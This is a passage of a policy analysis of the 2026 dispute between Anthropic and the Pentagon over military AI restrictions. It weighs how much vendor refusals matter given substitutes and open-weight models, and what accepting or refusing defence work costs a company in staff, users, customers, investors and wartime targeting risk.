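Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on 7 April, six weeks into the ban, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work before any general release. It briefed senior officials first and later gave government partners access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei and White House officials had "productive and constructive" discussions about it on 17 April. According to news reports from around then, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were deploying it. If the reports are right, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest of the department was removing its older ones.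 The government was still discussing Mythos with the company when Lin ruled in August.

Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that suppliers are not always interchangeable. Claude had close rivals by the summer, but Breaking Defense reported that Mythos was said to have significant cyber warfare capabilities, and officials apparently saw no equal substitute. The government will overlook a quarrel with a company to get a product that is clearly ahead of its rivals. Still, cyber defence was never among the uses Anthropic refused, so the episode does not show that the Pentagon would have accepted the two restrictions to get Mythos.

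### Models that no vendor can withhold

An army can also use a model without its developer's consent if the weights are openly available. According to Sankar, the Pentagon now uses one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron, and in May Michael called open-source AI "a new effort here at the department". Nvidia signed an agreement with the Pentagon, but if it later changed its mind, it could not stop the Pentagon from using a copy of the weights it already had.

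One company's refusal also makes little difference to armies that no American company would knowingly supply. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had turned an older Llama model into a military chatbot. They needed nothing from Meta beyond the published model. Their work is evidence that a small team could adapt an American model for military questions. It is much weaker evidence that any unit relied on the chatbot, because putting a chatbot into service takes much more than building one for a research paper. China also has its own open-weight models, from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its armed forces would therefore lose little if American companies stopped publishing theirs, and nothing if Anthropic or Google refused the Pentagon.

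### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show which assumptions matter. Suppose a vendor's model is worth 100 units a month to an army on some task, or 2,400 units over two years. The vendor refuses the army's terms, the army takes six months to replace the model, and the substitute is worth 95 units a month.

For a task the vendor's rules allow, the army keeps using the old model until the new one is ready, as the Pentagon did with Claude. It then loses 5 units a month for the remaining 18 months, or 90 units, about 4 per cent of the two-year total. For a task the rules forbid, it also has no model for the first six months and loses another 600 units, which brings the loss to 690 units, or 29 per cent. The refusal therefore delays the forbidden use by six months and hardly affects the allowed ones. Over ten years instead of two, the loss on the forbidden task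 would fall to about 10 per cent.

If the vendors of the two best models refuse, the army can still buy the third-best, which is worth 90 units. If every vendor of a closed model refuses, the army has to spend a year adapting an open-weight model worth 60.

| Who refuses | Substitute's monthly value | Months to replace | Loss on an allowed task | Loss on a forbidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 95 | 6 | 90 (4%) | 690 (29%) |
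| Two vendors | 90 | 6 | 180 (8%) | 780 (33%) |
| All vendors of closed models | 60 | 12 | 480 (20%) | 1,680 (70%) |

The second refusal adds only 90 units to the loss on a forbidden task, while the remaining refusals together add 900. A vendor that expects the others to sell can therefore conclude that its own refusal would achieve little, and all the vendors can reach this conclusion at the same time. The result depends heavily on the value of the open-weight model. If that model were worth 90 units and took six months to install, refusal by every vendor would achieve no more than refusal by two.

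Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in one day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. These are a seller's figures, but even if they overstate the gain several times over, an army would lose far more by having no model at all than by replacing one with another.

The calculation also assumes that the military wants to do what the company forbids. Michael says mass domestic surveillance is not the Pentagon's business, and there are no reports of the United States fielding offensive, fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had no plans for either use in 2026, Anthropic's refusal delayed nothing that year. If it did, a six-month delay was useful mainly because it gave others time to act, and Congress had enacted no limits on either use by early December. A delay can also do harm, for instance if the substitute makes more mistakes on the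 military's other tasks.

### What else followed from the refusals

The vendors did not act together in 2026, though their stated positions were close. On 27 February, the day it signed, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. The Pentagon planned a working group with the leading developers and cloud providers. A joint refusal might have given the companies more bargaining power, but OpenAI gave up its share by signing before it made these requests.

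The clause on purchased data added to OpenAI's contract in March is the new limit easiest to trace to Anthropic's refusal. The public backlash that led to it was strong largely because OpenAI had signed within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Anthropic had also made purchased data a public issue the day before. OpenAI might have asked for the clause anyway, but the version it signed in February did not include it.

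Other consequences of the dispute work against vendors that want limits. The Pentagon had planned since December 2025 to put several models on GenAI.mil, and Michael told reporters that relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The dispute sped up the extension of this existing policy to the classified networks, where the next company to refuse will have seven competitors already approved. A Breaking Defense headline described Trump's June order against disabling or modifying military AI without approval as an attempt to avoid a repeat of the Anthropic "debacle".

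The dispute is less clearly linked to action in Congress. Lawmakers complained in a letter of 2 July that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about safeguards in the eight classified agreements (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The dispute clearly brought such contracts to public attention, and the Senate committee's limits on autonomous weapons followed within months. But members of Congress had been trying to restrict purchases of personal data since well before 2026, and nobody can say which of this year's bills would have existed without Anthropic's refusal.

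Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's restrictions, and some Google DeepMind researchers later resigned over Google's own Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon's search for substitutes probably led Google to sign sooner, but according to Axios, the New York Times had reported before the ban that Google was "close" to a classified deal. The resignations were a response to Google's decision, whereas in 2018 the staff protest made Google refuse.

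## What accepting or refusing defence work costs a company

A company that sells AI to an army may lose staff and users who object, while one that refuses may lose business from the government and from contractors that depend on it. Both kinds of loss occurred in 2026, when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon and Anthropic rejected its terms. Most of the large figures in the dispute are forecasts by people with an interest in the outcome, and the measured losses are much smaller.

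### Staff

The 2018 protest at Google is still the clearest case of employees changing a company's decision about military work. By April, more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai about Project Maven. It began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", the New York Times reported. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, roughly 5 per cent of the 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned, according to Gizmodo. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019.

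Maven was a small contract for Google. Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, put its value at $9 million, though internal emails obtained by journalists mentioned $15 million and hopes of far more. The larger loss may have come in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, and Google won a share of the replacement contract in 2022, so refusing had kept it out of this market for a few years at most.

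Other companies have overridden similar protests without obvious harm. In February 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract worth up to $479 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them, and the work went ahead. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus.

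In 2026 employees again organised in large numbers, but with less effect. Hundreds of people at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed the February letter supporting Anthropic's restrictions, and hundreds at Google signed the April letter against classified work. Google signed its classified agreement that month. Alphabet now has about 190,000 employees, so even 1,000 signatures would be only half a per cent of its workforce, a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. That comparison understates the pressure if the signatories were mostly AI researchers, who are hard to replace.

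The resignations were few but prominent. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, left on 7 March 2026 over the Pentagon agreement. She objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its safeguards. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left Google DeepMind over Google's military work. None of these departures reversed an agreement. OpenAI renegotiated its terms, but it announced the changes five days before Kalinowski resigned.

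In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's sales to armed forces. A recognised union has bargaining rights that the signatories of a petition lack. But British law protects strikes only over employment matters such as pay, conditions and dismissals, so a strike over an employer's choice of customers could expose the union to a lawsuit.

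In a court brief, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the penalties against Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand the technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They objected to the government's actions rather than their employers', so the brief is poor evidence of discontent at OpenAI or Google.

Protesters may also be a minority in their profession. In 2019 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. More than three quarters felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. The sample is small, and the survey predates ChatGPT and the war with Iran. Still, if the pattern holds, a company that refuses all defence work will also disappoint some of its staff.

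### Users

Users reacted to OpenAI's agreement within a day. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI signed, US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from Friday, according to estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower published by TechCrunch. The usual daily change over the previous month had been 9 per cent. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday. Claude's downloads rose by 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

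These percentages reflect a real reaction, but the underlying numbers are unpublished. If 50,000 Americans normally deleted the app each day (a figure invented for illustration), a rise of 295 per cent would bring the total to nearly 200,000. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users worldwide, so the company would have lost about 0.02 per cent of them. Some of those people may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or returned later.

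The dispute also explains only part of Claude's rise. Claude was outside the top 100 apps at the end of January but spent much of February in the top 20, before the Pentagon acted. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February, mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The dispute probably turned steady growth into a jump, and Anthropic's refusal brought it far more publicity than it could have bought.

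The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, had begun some weeks before the Pentagon agreement, over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump, and over US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. In early March the organisers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. They counted people who had pledged to leave or shared the campaign's messages as well as those who had cancelled subscriptions, so the lost revenue must have been smaller than the total suggests.

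It is harder to say how long the effect lasted. Sensor Tower's comparison covers a few days, and a daily percentage change returns to normal even if none of the people who left come back. A better measure would be how many paying subscribers OpenAI lost over the following months, compared with a similar period without a scandal, but OpenAI has not published that figure. The best evidence that the reaction worried OpenAI is that it added the surveillance clauses to its contract within three days.

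Opinion polls give some idea of how many people might object, but not how many would switch products. In late 2020, in a survey commissioned by the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use of these weapons in war. The question described them as systems that could select and attack targets without human intervention. About three in five respondents were opposed and about one in five were in favour.

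The wording probably increased opposition, because it did not mention defensive uses such as shooting down missiles. It also concerned weapons, and people who oppose those may not mind an army using ChatGPT for travel forms. To predict a boycott, a company would have to ask its own users what they would do if it signed a particular contract, and then check whether they did it.

### Business customers

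Corporate customers matter much more to Anthropic than app downloads. By its own account, they supply about 80 per cent of its revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year. Many also sell to the US government, so the measures Trump and Hegseth announced gave them a reason to drop Claude regardless of the model's quality or their own views on autonomous weapons.

Anthropic described the damage in sworn declarations to the California court, and trade associations described the effect on their members in briefs to the D.C. Circuit. Four of the associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council, filed the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (TechNet, 2026). The table separates harm that had already occurred from harm the companies feared.

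| Effect | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts | Anthropic | Count of enquiries |
| A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for work for the Food and Drug Administration | Anthropic | Actual loss, size of the affected work unstated |
| Contractors ended contracts and froze partnerships | TechNet | Actual losses, without totals or names |
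| Replacing Claude would take some members at least six months | TechNet | Estimate |
| Anthropic would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue | Anthropic | Forecast, if all the penalties stood |
| Anthropic would lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 | Anthropic | Forecast, if all the penalties stood |

The government did not dispute Anthropic's account of customers' reactions. But a customer that asked its lawyers to look into Claude in March may still have renewed its contract in April. The partner that switched is a clearer example of lost business. Its customer, the Food and Drug Administration, is a civilian agency to which neither supply chain risk designation applied. Trump's order to all agencies probably caused the switch, which suggests that the order did harm the narrower designations could not have done.

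The forecast of lost billions looks inconsistent with what Anthropic told its customers. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, arguing that the designation covered Claude only where a customer used it directly in a Pentagon contract. Anthropic sued four days later and had to persuade a judge that it faced serious harm.

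Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing the legal reach of one designation, while the forecast assumed that Anthropic could not do business with any federal agency or defence contractor. A few large contractors can also account for a lot of revenue. Even so, each statement suited its audience, and the forecast is best read as an upper limit.

The Pentagon's removal memorandum also led other companies to spend money on lawyers and engineers to rebuild products that already worked. TechNet said its members use Claude to write and test their own products, and often cannot tell afterwards which code came from it. The memorandum allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The associations reported that contracting officers often wanted answers within days or weeks, well before the 180-day deadline.

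The Air Force's research laboratory, by contrast, did not formally notify its contractors until July, so TechNet's account may describe the most demanding offices. The associations supported Anthropic and did not publish a total for their members' costs.

Small firms are least able to absorb such costs. ACT (2026), an association of small software developers, gave the court examples based on conversations with its members. In one, a two-person company that sells logistics software to a Pentagon contractor used Claude to write its tests. In another, a developer relies on more than 800 open-source packages and cannot know whether Claude helped to write any of them. The association expected some firms to run separate versions of their work on different models so they could promise certain customers a product without Claude. These scenarios are plausible, but the association did not measure how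 common they are.

Keeping quiet can also harm a company. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, as the 38 AI employees had warned. This effect would be nearly impossible to measure, because a company that stays silent leaves no record of what it would have said.

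There is much less evidence that business customers punish vendors for accepting military work. The Pentagon's use of ChatGPT gives a hospital or bank no legal reason to stop using it, and changing models takes effort. OpenAI seems to have been hurt mainly in its reputation with individual users and staff, while Anthropic was hurt through companies that also sold to the government.

### Investors

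Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion on 12 February 2026, two weeks before the ban. By the end of May investors had put in another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The company published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Its shares rose 17 per cent that day, giving the company a market value of about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

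Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the ban and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report. It also said the dispute could harm its reputation whatever the courts decided. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

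The company cited a second clash with the government. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. The interruption was brief but affected all users of both models, whereas the Pentagon's designation affected only defence work. In the passages Reuters quoted, Anthropic warned that such measures could happen again but did not blame the restrictions on its refusal.

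Around the same time, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth celebrated having "kicked Anthropic out of our building". An investor would reasonably see a hostile government as a risk to Anthropic's whole business, even without proof that one dispute had led to the other.

Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of actual losses. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omission. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that such warnings are common and that SpaceX's filing also discussed its relationship with the government. Anthropic used the word "may" in its warning, and the published accounts of the prospectus give no figure for revenue already lost.

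The rise in Anthropic's value shows only that other factors outweighed any loss from its refusal, not that there was no loss. By the company's own count, its annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, grew from $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in April. If the dispute had cost it $3 billion of annual sales, again an invented figure, revenue would otherwise have reached more than $33 billion, and an outsider could not have detected the loss from the growth figures.

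Lin's injunction of 26 March also suspended most of the penalties less than a month after they began. Anthropic had based its forecast on those penalties, but the government never had the chance to enforce them for a full year. When investors bought shares in November, the remaining designation covered only the Pentagon's own supply chain. The listing is therefore evidence of what it costs to lose one large customer, but not much evidence of what would have happened if every military supplier in the country had stopped buying Claude.

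The dispute could even have raised the company's value, if the publicity brought in customers who liked its position. Nobody can separate this effect from that of better models, and the share price moves for too many other reasons to show it. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing but stood about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

The direct loss was small by comparison. The Pentagon had committed $2.0 million to Anthropic's prototype agreement by August 2025. Sales through Palantir and other contractors were probably worth more, but Anthropic's public court papers give the risk to those sales as a percentage, without the underlying revenue.

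Anthropic's owners also have less power to punish a refusal than most shareholders do. It is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint a majority of the directors. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes for the remaining directors. Shareholders who thought the refusal too expensive could sell their shares, which would lower the price, but they could not vote the managers out. A conventional company with impatient investors, slower growth or one dominant government customer would find it much harder to make the same refusal.

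### When a company becomes a target

Selling to an army can also make a company's property a lawful target in war. International law allows forces to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Under the usual definition, from the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but most governments accept the definition as customary law.

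A data centre that runs a targeting system for an army at war probably meets both conditions. One that only stores hospital records does not, even if its owner sells cloud services to the same army elsewhere. Many commercial data centres do both military and civilian work, and the military use can make the building a military objective. The attacker must still compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive. The harm from cutting off a hospital's records could weigh heavily in that comparison.

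The United States defines military targets more broadly than most countries do. Its military manual also counts some objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. An opponent that adopted this reasoning could argue that a large technology company's revenue or services support the American war effort, even if the machines it attacked were not used for military work.

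This danger became real at the start of March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, when drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Banks and other businesses in the Gulf lost services. Later that month Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, listed facilities of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir as possible targets.

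Another Iranian news agency, Fars, linked the attack in Bahrain to data centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. This explanation comes from the attacker's side, and Iran also hit airports and energy facilities in the Gulf. Whether the strikes were lawful depends on what was running in the buildings and what the attackers knew about it, and neither is public. The attacks are good evidence that having a military customer gives an enemy a justification for striking a supplier, but weaker evidence that Iran would have spared the buildings if Amazon had sold nothing to the Pentagon.

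The owner may have to pay much of the cost, because ordinary commercial property insurance usually excludes acts of war. A vendor can reduce the risk by keeping military work in separate buildings, as cloud companies already do for classified American data. The protocol also asks governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. But separation helps only if the enemy knows about it and believes it.

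A company's employees have stronger legal protection from attack than its buildings. Civilians become lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this as an act likely to cause direct military harm to one side in support of the other. An engineer who trains a general-purpose model in San Francisco is too remote from any attack to meet this definition. An engineer working inside a combatant command, as OpenAI's agreement allows, might meet it while adjusting a model to select targets for a particular strike, but probably not while repairing a login page.

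People who work inside a military objective can die in an attack on it, although the attacker must count their deaths as civilian harm. They could include a data centre technician who has never seen a defence contract.

A company that refuses defence work can still be exposed through its cloud provider. Claude runs partly on Amazon's cloud, so Anthropic depends on the data centres of a company that has agreed to the Pentagon's terms. A vendor could take a host's military customers into account when choosing where to run its models, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the largest American cloud providers, all signed classified agreements in 2026.
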